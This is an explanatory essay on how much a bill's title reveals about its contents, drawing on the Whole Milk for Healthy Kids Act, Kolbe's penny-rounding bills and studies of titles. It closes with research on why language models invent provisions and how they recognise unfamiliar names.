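# How an AI assistant should answer questions about legislation it knows only by title

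## What a bill's title and public record contain

People often ask AI assistants what legislation does, mostly by name. A parent who has seen a headline might type "What does the Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act do?" The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. If the training text included little about the bill beyond its name, the model has little more than those six words to draw on. It can still produce several fluent paragraphs of provisions, and the parent can't easily tell which of them, if any, are in the bill. How the assistant should answer depends on what a legislature publishes about a bill and how small a part of that record the name is.

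A bill is a proposed law. An act, as most people use the word, is a bill that has become law. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (CRS, the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress), explains how a bill becomes law. Both chambers must pass it. It then becomes law if the president signs it, if the president leaves it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session, or if Congress overrides the president's veto.

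The title of an American bill does not show whether it has become law. Drafters word a bill as it would read once enacted, so its name includes "Act" from the day it is introduced. Congress also heads a bill "An Act" as soon as one chamber has passed it. The U.S. Senate's *Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act* had that heading in November 2025, almost eight weeks before it became law. A question about "the So-and-so Act" may therefore concern a law in force or a proposal that never came to a vote.

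### The parts of the record

The U.S. Senate's *Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act of 2025* (2025) is a convenient example because it is short enough to read in full. Since the 2011–12 school year, schools in the federal lunch program had been able to serve only low-fat and skim milk. Senator Roger Marshall and ten cosponsors introduced the bill on January 23, 2025, to change that. The table shows its public record.

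| Part of the record | Who produces it | In this case | Does it state what the bill would do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and Congress | The chamber where the bill starts | S. 222, 119th Congress | No |
| Short title | Sponsor and drafters | Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act of 2025 | By hint only |
| Long title | Sponsor; Congress may amend it | Amends the school lunch law to allow whole milk, "and for other purposes" | In outline |
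| Sponsor | The member who introduces the bill | Senator Marshall | No |
| Text | Sponsor's staff and congressional lawyers, then anyone whose amendment passes | Four published versions | Yes |
| Summary | CRS analysts | A few paragraphs on one version | Yes, at second hand |
| Actions and status | The two chambers | Public Law 119-69, January 14, 2026 | No, but they show whether the text is law |

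A bill's number is the most useful item for finding the right document. A bill typically receives the next number in sequence, as CRS explains in its *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and the sequence restarts with each two-year Congress. "S. 222" therefore identifies a single bill only when the Congress is also given. Only members can introduce bills, and each chamber's nonpartisan lawyers usually help them with the wording. Killion notes that government agencies and interest groups may also supply language, so the sponsor's name doesn't reliably show who wrote the text.

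The short title is the brief name by which people may cite the bill. It is optional, and drafters often choose it to win support as well as to describe the bill. The long title, which Congress calls the official title, is the formal statement of purpose at the head of the bill. The *Glossary* of Congress.gov, the public database of federal legislation, also lists popular titles, which are informal names such as "the health care reform bill" that usually don't appear in the official text.

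Killion notes that the short title becomes part of the law on enactment, while the long title, which comes before the words "Be it enacted", does not. For someone who wants to know what a bill does, it matters more that neither title creates a right or a duty, forbids anything or sets a penalty. Courts may use a title to settle a doubt about the text, but not to override text that is plain.

For S. 222, the long title is the better guide because it identifies the statute the bill amends and the program it affects, while the short title does not mention schools. But Killion quotes two veteran drafters who warn that parliamentary maneuvering can leave a bill with a long title bearing "little or no relationship" to its contents. Other long titles are accurate but useless to an outsider. The official U.S. House list, *House Bills Which Have Become Public Laws*, describes the tax and spending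 law of July 2025 only as providing for reconciliation under a numbered budget resolution, which reveals none of the law's tax rates.

The operative text of S. 222, as Marshall introduced it, fits on a page. It requires schools to offer a variety of milk, which may include whole, flavored, lactose-free and other kinds. When a child's disability calls for a substitute, a written statement from a parent or guardian is enough, whereas the old law required one from a physician. The bill also excludes milk fat from the limit on saturated fat in school meals. A careful reader could have guessed from the title that the bill concerned whole milk, but could not have guessed the parental statement or the milk fat exemption with confidence, though both were in the bill from the start.

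The summary is the part most readers will use. According to the *Glossary*, CRS analysts write a short summary, under a length limit, when a member introduces a bill, and a longer one when a committee reports the bill or a chamber passes it. Each summary has labels for its date and version, which are easy to overlook. On the *Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act of 2025* page at OurCongress, an independent site for voters, the bill's status is "Enacted", but the overview below it is labeled "Introduced in Senate". The status is right, but the overview describes a text that Congress later changed.

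Committee reports are another official explanation of a bill, and often a fuller one. The House requires a committee to write a report when it sends a bill to the floor, but the Senate does not (CRS, *Federal Legislative History*, 2025). The Senate committee wrote no report for S. 222.

### One name, several texts

Congress publishes a bill again as it moves. GovInfo's *Congressional Bills* (2024), a guide on the Government Publishing Office's document site, defines more than fifty kinds of version. Most readers need four of them:

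- The introduced version is the bill as a member first submits it.
- The reported version is the text that a committee sends to its chamber, with any changes the committee recommends.
- The engrossed version is the official copy of what one chamber has passed.
- The enrolled version is the final copy, which both chambers have passed in identical form and which goes to the president.

An amendment to a bill can be small, or it can be an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces everything after the enacting clause with new text. This text may be close to the original or entirely different.

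CongressDocket's *Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act of 2025*, an independent tracker's page on S. 222, traces the bill from committee to law. The Senate agriculture committee reported it with a substitute text on July 10, 2025. The Senate passed it with an amendment on November 20, and the House passed it on December 15 after setting aside forty minutes for debate. The president signed it on January 14, 2026.

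As enacted, U.S. Congress' *Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act of 2025* (2026) has the same short and long titles as the bill of a year earlier, but it covers more. Schools may now offer nondairy drinks that match cow's milk in nutrition, under standards set by the secretary of agriculture. A new section adds food allergies to the training of school food workers. That section probably came from a second bill, the Protecting Children with Food Allergies Act of 2025, which the CongressDocket page lists as "incorporated". Someone who asks what became of the allergy bill would need to look inside the milk act. The only words in either title that could cover these additions are "and for other purposes", which were already there when the bill dealt only with milk.

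Several bills can also share a name at the same time. CRS's *Efforts to Return Higher-Fat Milks to the School Lunch Program* (2025) compares S. 222 with H.R. 649, the House's Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act. The two agree on whole milk, the parental statement and saturated fat. The House bill would also have stopped schools from buying milk from Chinese state-owned enterprises, as H.R. 1147 had proposed in the previous Congress. Neither the Senate bill nor the law includes that ban. The Library of Congress warned users of THOMAS, its earlier legislative database, that different bills may share a short title, that one bill may have several short titles for its separate parts, and that some of those apply only to certain versions of the bill.

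A proposal in the UK Parliament keeps the word "Bill" in its name until it becomes law, so the name alone usually shows whether a user is asking about a proposal or a statute. It may not show which proposal, because several bills can have the same or nearly the same name. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Presentation Bill)* lists 1,213 measures of a type that any member may introduce after giving notice. Four of them are called Green Belt (Protection) Bill, and two more are called Green Belt Protection Bill. The member formally introduces only the title, without a speech, and the text may come later.

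### What an assistant can draw on

An assistant's answer about a bill comes from the model's memory, from documents the assistant fetches, or both. Memory here means whatever training has left in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model cannot open a stored copy of S. 222 and check a clause. Retrieval means fetching documents while answering, through web search or a database such as Congress.gov. An assistant with retrieval can give the model the enacted text before it starts writing. Without retrieval, the model has only its memory and whatever the user has pasted into the conversation.

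Memory also has an end date. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data hold little or nothing. Its effect on the parent's question is easy to trace:

- With a cutoff in late 2024, the Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act in the data is most likely H.R. 1147, and an accurate recollection of that bill would wrongly put a ban on Chinese state-owned suppliers into the present law.
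- With a cutoff in spring 2025, the model may have learned the introduced text of S. 222. Its answer would leave out nondairy drinks and allergy training, and would describe a law as a pending bill.
- Only a model with data from 2026 could know from memory that the president had signed it.

In the first two cases, the model recalls something real but attaches it to the wrong bill or date. In confabulation, which many papers call "hallucination", the model presents a fluent, specific statement as fact without knowledge or evidence for it. For example, the assistant would be confabulating if it told the parent that the act pays for new refrigerators in school kitchens, since no version of S. 222 does that. The claim sounds plausible for a milk bill, so a reader who has only the title has no reason to doubt it.

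Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often statements made with that confidence are true. If an assistant makes a hundred claims about bills with 80 percent confidence in each, it is well calibrated at that level if about eighty are true and badly overconfident if only forty are. An assistant that knows almost nothing about S. 222 can still be well calibrated if it states its guesses with suitably low confidence.

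Abstention means declining to answer all or part of a question. Partial abstention suits questions about legislation well, because a bill's title often supports only one claim. The assistant could give the parent a limited but true answer by saying that the act, judging by its name, concerns whole milk for children, and by admitting that it doesn't know the detailed provisions or whether the bill has passed.

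### Why most bills leave little trace in training data

The milk act is an unusually favorable case because it became law, its subject is familiar, and CRS wrote a separate account of it. Most bills have none of these advantages. Members introduced 5,069 bills and about a thousand resolutions between January 3 and August 31, 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). In those eight months, committees reported 518 measures of all kinds, and 34 public bills became law, some of which may have been introduced in 2025. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine in detail. Most bills never get out of committee and die when the two-year Congress ends. A member who wants to try again must introduce a new bill under a new number.

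People have little reason to write about a bill that stalls. It probably gets a press release from its sponsor, entries on tracking sites, and later a mention in a list of failed proposals. Enacted laws can also go largely unnoticed. West makes this point in *Congress is busy with under-the-radar bipartisan legislation*, using records from GovTrack, a site that follows Congress.

The official texts are public, and GovInfo offers them for bulk download, so a model's training data may well include many of them. But a language model tends to recall best what appears in many places in its training data, so it is less likely to recall a clause that appears only in one official file and a few copies. It is much more likely to recall the bill's name, because every press release, tracker entry and list repeats it, often with nothing about the contents. The UK Parliament's page of presentation bills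 is an extreme example, with well over a thousand titles, some of them repeated several times, and no text from the bills' clauses.

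## What a short title tells a reader about a bill

Someone who asks what a bill does usually wants to know its policy area, the direction of the change, the legal mechanism (a ban, a grant, a new duty on an agency) and the figures, such as amounts and dates. A short title often reveals the policy area, sometimes the direction, less often the mechanism, and hardly ever a figure. How much it reveals depends largely on why the sponsors chose it.

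The earliest American laws had only long, descriptive titles. The title of the first, passed in 1789, accurately described its subject as "the Time and Manner of administering certain Oaths". Congress began to give laws official short titles in 1920 and did so consistently from the 1970s, according to *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?* (Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan, 2022). Sponsors soon began to write promotional titles, which are short titles meant more to attract support or attention than to describe the bill. One former congressman explained their appeal by saying that since September 11, 2001, nobody had wanted to vote against anything with the word "security" in it.

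### Types of short title

The table gives the main types and what a reader with no other information can reasonably infer from each.

| Type | Example | Policy area | Direction of change | Mechanism | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Price Rounding Act of 1989 | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Acronym | TLDR Act (Terms-of-service Labeling, Design, and Readability Act) | Usually, from the full wording | Sometimes | Seldom | No |
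| Victim's name | Megan's Law | Only if the reader knows the story | Prevention of a similar harm | No | No |
| Sponsor's name | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | No | No | No | No |
| Slogan | Justice for All Act of 2004 | Vaguely | Often only a claim that the change is good | Seldom | No |

Even a descriptive title can leave unclear whether a law tightens or loosens the rules. *Manipulating Public Law Favorability* (Jones, 2013) lists the UK's Banking Act 2009 and Energy Act 2010 among its examples of descriptive titles, and neither title shows which the law does. General knowledge sometimes helps. Westminster passed a Female Genital Mutilation Act in 2003, and the Scottish Parliament passed a Prohibition of Female Genital Mutilation (Scotland) Act with a similar aim in 2005. Only the Scottish title includes the word "prohibition", but a reader can safely assume that the Westminster act also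 prohibits the practice, whereas general knowledge doesn't support a similar assumption about a banking law.

When a bill's title is an acronym, the full wording is a better guide than the letters, which don't reliably identify the bill's subject. A journalist's database of congressional acronyms from 1973 to 2013, which Sheppard and colleagues used, has eight bills with FREE in their names and four with ADOPT. An acronym can also mislead readers about what a bill would do. *We Give Laws a Bad Name*, a later study that Sheppard helped to write, mentions a SAFE Act whose full name is the Secure Access to Firearms Enhancement Act. Someone who knew only that "the SAFE Act" concerned guns might well have guessed that it restricted them.

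A reader can learn almost nothing about a bill's contents from the name of a victim or sponsor. "Sarbanes-Oxley" is two surnames, while an earlier version of the same legislation had the much more informative title Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act. Victims' names are often added later. Irina Fanarraga, whose research Sheppard and colleagues discuss, found that over half of the victim-named laws she analyzed were first introduced as bills with no reference to a victim and passed only after sponsors reintroduced them with one. Many titles combine a personal name with a few descriptive words, as in the Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act, and a reader can use those words like any other description.

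Slogans vary most in how informative they are. "Justice for All" would fit almost any bill about courts, police or prisons. But the Reversing President Obama's Offshore Moratorium Act, which Republicans introduced during the Obama administration, is openly partisan and still identifies both the policy and what the sponsors wanted done to it. Their Reducing Barack Obama's Unsustainable Deficit Act states a goal but not the means, which might be spending cuts, higher taxes or a new budget procedure.

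A database from Yale Law School's library, which covers laws up to 2011, gives a rough idea of how common each type of title is. Among the official short titles of laws from after 1970, 26 percent honor somebody, 18 percent are acronyms, 12 percent are political descriptions, and victims and sponsors account for 11 percent each. Only 5 percent are plain descriptions, but the other types can also tell a reader what a law is about. The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, for example, honors a person, and its title also shows that the subject is pay.

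### Jim Kolbe's rounding bills

The loose link between a bill's name and its contents is easiest to see when the same proposal is given different names. Representative Jim Kolbe of Arizona spent years trying to have shops round cash payments to the nearest nickel, so that nobody would need pennies. Sheppard and colleagues use his bills to illustrate the move toward promotional titles.

| Year | Short title | Shared core | Other contents |
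|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Price Rounding Act | Rounding to 5 cents | Limits on pennies as legal tender; pennies for collectors |
| 2001 | Legal Tender Modernization Act | Rounding to 5 cents | Commemorative $2 notes; a fixed design for the $1 note; engraving work for foreign governments; accounting for the profit on coins |
| 2006 | Currency Overhaul for an Industrious Nation (COIN) Act | Rounding to 5 cents | Commemorative $2 notes; an eventual end to $1 notes; transfer of the Mint; two studies; new quarters; and more |

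The *Price Rounding Act of 1989*, a U.S. House bill, is about a page long. Representative Hayes of Louisiana introduced it with Kolbe as cosponsor, although Sheppard and colleagues credit it to Kolbe. Sellers would round the total, after tax, to the nearest five cents, so a $4.97 purchase would cost $4.95 and a $4.98 purchase would cost $5.00. The bill exempted payments by check, card or electronic transfer, as well as totals of two cents or less.

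"Price Rounding" is about as informative as a two-word title can be, since it gives both the subject and the mechanism. But a reader who took it literally would expect shops to change their shelf prices, when the bill rounded only the total, and only for people paying cash. The title doesn't mention pennies or the five-cent unit, and a reader wouldn't guess from it that pennies would remain legal tender only up to 25 cents and only in multiples of five. The long title is clearer on the main point, since it describes a method for removing one-cent pieces from cash transactions.

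By 2001 the bill's name no longer included the word "rounding". The Congressional Record's *CRI 2001 MONEY* (2001), an index of that year's proceedings, describes the bill only as one to modernize the country's legal tender. A reader could infer that it concerned money, but "modernize" could mean introducing plastic banknotes, a digital dollar or some other change.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Currency Overhaul for an Industrious Nation (COIN) Act* (2006) has eleven sections. Section 3 contains the rounding rule, which uses the same final digits as in 1989 but drops the limits on paying in pennies. The other sections go well beyond the name. One would have moved the Mint and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing from the Treasury to the Federal Reserve. Another would have ended the ordinary dollar bill under the heading "Recognition of market demand for $1 circulating coin", since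 section headings, like titles, can be promotional. Federal Reserve banks would have had to stop issuing $1 notes once at least a billion $1 coins had gone into circulation in each of two calendar years.

Press coverage gave the bill another name. CNNMoney's *Kill-the-penny bill introduced* (Zappone, 2006) reported that it would force the rounding of all cash transactions, which was nearly right. Kolbe called it "a comprehensive bill", according to Numismatic News' *Kolbe looks to revamp U.S. money*. An assistant that knew only the CNNMoney headline would know that the bill was aimed at the penny, but nothing about rounding, the Mint or the dollar bill.

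Sheppard and colleagues disagree that the names changed because the bills' contents grew. They point out that the 2006 bill could have kept the 2001 title and still been accurate, and that the 1989 bill could also have had an acronym. They suggest N.I.C.K.L.E., in which the last three letters stand for "Keeping Loot Easily".

The idea became law under a fourth name when the president signed the Common Cents Act on November 20, 2026, according to The White House's *H.R. 10167* (2026). A reader who gets the pun can infer that the law has to do with pennies, but not whether rounding is compulsory. H.R. 3074, a 2025 bill with the same short title, would "require" rounding, according to its long title in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, as Kolbe's bill would have. The law "lets" businesses round, in the wording of WWAYTV3's *Trump signs Common Cents Act into law* (2026). Daily Voice's *Penny's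 Formal End Nears As Congress Passes Bill Updating Cash Transactions* (2026) adds that the permission applies when exact change isn't available. To a shopkeeper, whether rounding is required or optional is probably the most important thing about the law.

### Titles that critics call misleading

Some short titles are false, not just incomplete. Jones cites a case from a textbook on Congress in which "An Act to Reduce Taxation" raised the tax on every item it covered. He also cites political scientist Sanford Schram's complaint that the Family Support Act of 1988 was almost entirely about welfare.

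Most disputes are less clear-cut. In 2021 President Biden released a large infrastructure proposal called the American Jobs Plan. The name was not yet the short title of a bill, but the argument over it was typical. Angela Bradbery, who teaches public interest communications, described both sides in the business newspaper PBN. Republicans said the proposal was neither an infrastructure plan nor a jobs plan, because it stretched the meaning of "infrastructure" and its job figures were doubtful. The White House said it was both, because somebody has to be hired to build roads and bridges, upgrade transit and replace lead water pipes.

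The two sides disagreed about the plan's likely effects and which of them belonged in its name, not about its contents. When supporters put jobs, safety or fairness in a bill's title, they are predicting what the bill will do. A reader who took "Jobs Plan" as a description of the contents might expect hiring subsidies or training courses, and probably wouldn't think of lead pipes.

The published counts of titles measure style, not how often titles mislead. In a separate study, which Sheppard and colleagues summarize, Jones sorted the titles of laws from 1973 to 2011 into personalized names, names that promise an action or a virtue, acronyms, and bland or technical names. He found a marked shift toward personal names and acronyms in the last two decades of that period, along with more emotive wording. Chris Sagers found about three statutes with acronym titles in American history before 1988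 and nearly a hundred in the 27 years after. Neither count compares the titles with the contents of the laws, so a rise in promotional titles is not evidence of an equal rise in misleading ones.

There is some reason to think that false titles are the minority. Sheppard and colleagues, who want Congress to stop giving laws promotional names, describe deceptive titles as occasional. *We Give Laws a Bad Name* is harsher about the practice but accepts that such names often describe their laws fairly. The legislature's rules also matter. The Scottish Parliament forbids promotional language in titles, and Jones found that several American states with strict drafting rules were more likely than Congress to give their laws plain, descriptive names. An assistant therefore has better grounds for taking a Scottish title at face value than a congressional one. But assuming that every congressional bill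 does the opposite of what its title suggests would be a mistake, because that is also guessing a bill's contents from its name.

### Experiments on readers

Sponsors evidently believe names affect how people see a bill, and several experiments suggest they are partly right. Sheppard and colleagues wrote three imaginary laws. One was meant to appeal to liberals and restricted police use of facial recognition. Another was meant for conservatives and limited church closures during a pandemic. The third was meant to be nonpartisan and made it easier to adopt children orphaned by the opioid crisis. Each law had four possible titles: a bill number, two sponsors' surnames, an acronym or a victim's name. The church law, for instance, was S.1761, the Wall-Johns Act, the SPIRIT Act or Reverend Tim's Law.

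The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the answers of 524 of the 791 adults who began. Each person read all three laws, with titles assigned at random, and rated each from one to ten stars. Participants then did a 90-second word search, after which they had to type the law's name and pick the right description of it from four.

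The abstract reports a shift in favorability from six to nine on the ten-point scale, but this rounding exaggerates the difference. Right-leaning readers gave the church law an average of 8.53 when it was called SPIRIT and 6.38 when it was called Reverend Tim's Law, a gap of just over two points. Only 21 people were in the SPIRIT group. Left-leaning readers gave the same law between 4.60 and 5.11 whatever its name, differences small enough to be chance. The titles made no significant difference to either group's opinion of the other two laws. The finding may well be real, but it is one of many comparisons, and it tests an acronym against a victim's name rather than against a plain description.

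The results on memory are stronger. For the facial recognition law, 77 percent of readers recalled the acronym, 60 percent the victim's name, 41 percent the sponsors' names and 24 percent the number. The acronym also beat the number for the other two laws. But readers who remembered the name were no better at saying what the law did. The content question may have been too easy to show a difference, since every group got at least 88 percent right for the facial recognition law. It is also easy to be more memorable than a bill number, and an ordinary descriptive title might have been as memorable as an acronym.

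Jones had run a similar survey at the University of Stirling. He gave 258 undergraduates short news stories about four real British and Scottish bills and varied the names. A bill about violent crime, for example, could be the Violent Crime Act, the Violent Crime Reduction Act, the Common Sense Violent Crime Act or the Kim Rogers Violent Crime Act. Support was 62 percent when bills had personal names and 49 percent when they had technical ones. Opposition stayed at 13 or 14 percent whatever the name, so the names seem to have swayed people who would otherwise have been undecided.

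This evidence is weaker than it looks. The differences across all five types of title were not statistically significant, although the difference between personal and technical names was. The ranking of the title types also changed from bill to bill. The plain Violent Crime Act drew 57 percent support, compared with 48 percent for the Violent Crime Reduction Act. The stories with personal names also had an extra line explaining who the person was, which may have won sympathy by itself.

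Later work makes that explanation more likely. A team led by the psychologist Krystia Reed ran three experiments in which more than 670 people read a proposed law either with or without a victim's name and story. Approval was higher with the name and story, and *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), an announcement from Reed's university, UTEP, attributes the increase mainly to the story. An assistant that knows only the title "Taylor's Law" has the name but not the story, so if it made one up, it would be adding the more persuasive part.

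Unlike those experiments, *We Give Laws a Bad Name* used deliberately misleading names. It tested apt and inapt versions of both acronym titles and the names of political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on campaigns. In the PAC part, people rated four proposed laws before and after learning which PAC was behind each one. In Sheppard's examples, from *Brian Sheppard's Techdirt Profile*, the backer of a left-leaning environmental law might be Save the Earth, Americans for Oil or simply Smith. News Arena India puts the number of participants at more than 650. The largest effect came from misleading PAC names, which describe a bill's backer rather than the bill itself. They raised support when they falsely suggested that the law matched a reader's politics and lowered it when they falsely suggested the reverse. Acronym titles also changed opinions, in a wider range of conditions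 than in the 2022 study.

In all of these studies, readers had a description of the law as well as its title. The studies show that a title can influence people's opinion of contents they have already seen, and that it can stick in memory. They don't show how well people can work out a bill's contents from its title alone, as an assistant that knows only the title would have to, or how often real titles would mislead them. They do give an assistant a reason to be careful with a sponsor's adjectives. An assistant can report that a bill is called the Fair Sentencing Act, but saying that the bill makes sentencing fairer would repeat the sponsor's argument as if it were a provision.

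### Inferring purpose in United States v. Windsor

Judges also disagree about how much a title reveals. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the part of the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 that kept the federal government from recognizing same-sex marriages. One issue was whether Congress had passed the law out of disapproval of gay people, and *SCOTUS Short Title Turmoil* (Jones, 2013) traces how the law's name became evidence on that question.

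Edith Windsor's lawyer told the justices that the Defense of Marriage Act's title made its purpose clear, since the act was a defense against the marriages of gay people. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, the government's lawyer, agreed that the name mattered. He argued that if Congress had merely wanted uniform rules for federal benefits, it could have called the law the Federal Uniform Marriage Benefits Act.

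Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted the point in his majority opinion. He cited a 1996 House report that referred to moral disapproval of homosexuality and described the bill as "appropriately entitled". If any doubt remained about the purpose, he wrote, "the title of the Act confirms it". Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought that a "banal title" and a few snippets of legislative history were far too little evidence to conclude that Congress had acted out of malice. He added that evidence so specific to one statute would be irrelevant in future cases about other statutes.

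Kennedy's argument is stronger than an inference from the title alone, because the House report had already stated the purpose and endorsed the name. Without the report, Roberts's objection has more force, because "defense of marriage" could describe a bill to discourage divorce or to cut taxes on couples. Jones doubts that the majority would have found any sign of hostility in a "Marriage Act of 1996", even with identical provisions. He would have nonpartisan officials name bills instead of sponsors, preferably the lawyers who already draft bills for each chamber.

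The justices were arguing only about motive. They had the text, so they didn't need the title to know what the act did. The act defined marriage, for every federal law, as the union of one man and one woman. Because of that definition, Windsor got a federal estate tax bill after her wife died, which no reader could have worked out from the words "Defense of Marriage".

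## How a language model turns a title into invented provisions

Suppose a parent asks about the Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act, and the model has little information beyond the name. It might correctly say that the act lets schools serve whole milk, then invent believable provisions: a grant program to help schools buy refrigerators, $20 million a year for the Department of Agriculture to run it, and priority for rural districts.

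An answer like this probably takes shape in four steps:

1. The words of the title call up similar legislation. In the training text, "milk", "healthy" and "kids" often occur near school meals, nutrition standards and federal grants, so these topics become likely material for the answer.
2. The question presupposes that whoever answers it knows the contents. People who explain in print what an act does have usually read the act or a summary. The training text therefore tends to continue with provisions, and seldom with an admission of ignorance.
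3. The model generates a typical provision. Grants are common in bills about school food, which makes a grant a likely continuation even though nothing ties one to this bill.
4. Later sentences build on the invention. A language model writes a few characters at a time, and whatever it has written becomes part of the input for what comes next. After a sentence about a grant, the likeliest continuations are an amount, an agency and a rule about who gets priority.

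This account is an inference from several lines of research, none of which used the titles of bills. The last step is the easiest to observe. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfill as written. One asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a software package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an installation command, a usage example, a list of options, a variant for a second programming language and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. Asked about another fictional package, MiniMax-M3, which fabricated least often in the study, attributed it to Microsoft. An invented sponsor could likewise make an answer about a bill seem credible, because a reader who sees a senator's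 name has less reason to check the rest.

Package names are a fair comparison for bill titles, since both are short, use ordinary words and hint at a purpose. The models caught a misspelled package name 86 percent of the time, but they wrote code for a correctly spelled fictional one 94 percent of the time. The fabrication rate rose by 21 percentage points when a request sounded like routine work instead of a question. If the same holds for legislation, "Write a memo on the main provisions of the So-and-so Act" is a riskier request than "What is the So-and-so Act?"

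Rewording the question is unlikely to help if the model never learned what the act says. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" more narrowly than usual, to mean a confident error that persists however the question is phrased. If some rewording brings out the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion", because the model had the information and misapplied it. The researchers tested 14 methods of detecting or reducing errors on two models, and found that the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. A parent who asks about the milk act again in different words may get a different list of invented provisions.

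### Why accurate training text still produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that base models would make errors even if every training document were true. A base model is the product of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

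The proof compares writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random but plausible falsehoods. Any base model can serve as a test-taker: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that

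error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible falsehoods, so V/E is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

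To see how the formula works, suppose someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, and ignore leap years. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. Without any information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the test marks every date as false, including the right one. The model is therefore wrong on the true half of the test, for an error rate of one half. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate in writing of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which is almost exactly how often a date picked at random is wrong.

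How much this matters overall depends on how many facts are rare. For facts that no pattern predicts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate close to what they call the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably haven't appeared at all.

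Legislation fits this model only in part. Some provisions follow a pattern and can be guessed from the title, such as a whole milk act allowing whole milk. Figures, dates and exceptions are much more like birthdays, which a pattern doesn't predict. Nothing in the name of Kolbe's COIN Act would help a model predict how many $1 coins had to enter circulation before the dollar bill was discontinued. That figure probably appeared more than once in the training text, through copies of the official file, but its frequency is closer to that of an obscure person's birthday than to that of Einstein's. Invention is therefore likely to be most common in the details that a title reveals least about.

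The proof does not show that assistants must invent things, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would imitate its training text poorly. Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance too, but they argue that it often fails to, partly because most of the tests that developers compete on give no credit for saying "I don't know."

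"Why Language Models Hallucinate" takes its examples from finished assistants, not base models. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three titles were wrong, but they would have looked normal on a computer science dissertation. ChatGPT's was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

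### How a model recognizes a name

An assistant could stop before the third step if the model detected that it had no information about the bill. Some models have such a mechanism for names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

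The researchers then examined each model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity into many "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing. A few features responded almost exclusively to known names, and a few others to unknown ones. The same features did this for all four kinds of name, which suggests that they track familiarity in general more than anything specific to sport or film.

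Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect answers by altering them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question, and removing it made refusals much rarer. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. This seems to happen partly because some components that fetch facts about a name draw less on the name when it registers as unknown. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

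Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to refuse by default. Features that lead to an "I can't answer" response activate whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for his name suppress the refusal and the model says basketball. The model declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognize. When researchers strengthened the features for familiar names during the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

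The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the features for familiar names, and these had suppressed the refusal. When researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined to answer.

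A bill's title could cause the same failure in two ways. Its individual words might be so familiar that the model treats an unknown title as known, or the whole title might be familiar from press releases and lists that never describe the bill's contents. Both explanations are inferences, since none of this research tested the titles of bills. There is some evidence against the first. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", although each is one word away from a famous title. These are only two examples from one small model, but they make the second explanation look likelier. If it is correct, the risk may be greatest for moderately well-known bills. A model might decline to describe a bill it has never come across and describe a landmark law correctly, but invent contents for a bill that has often been in the news by name alone.

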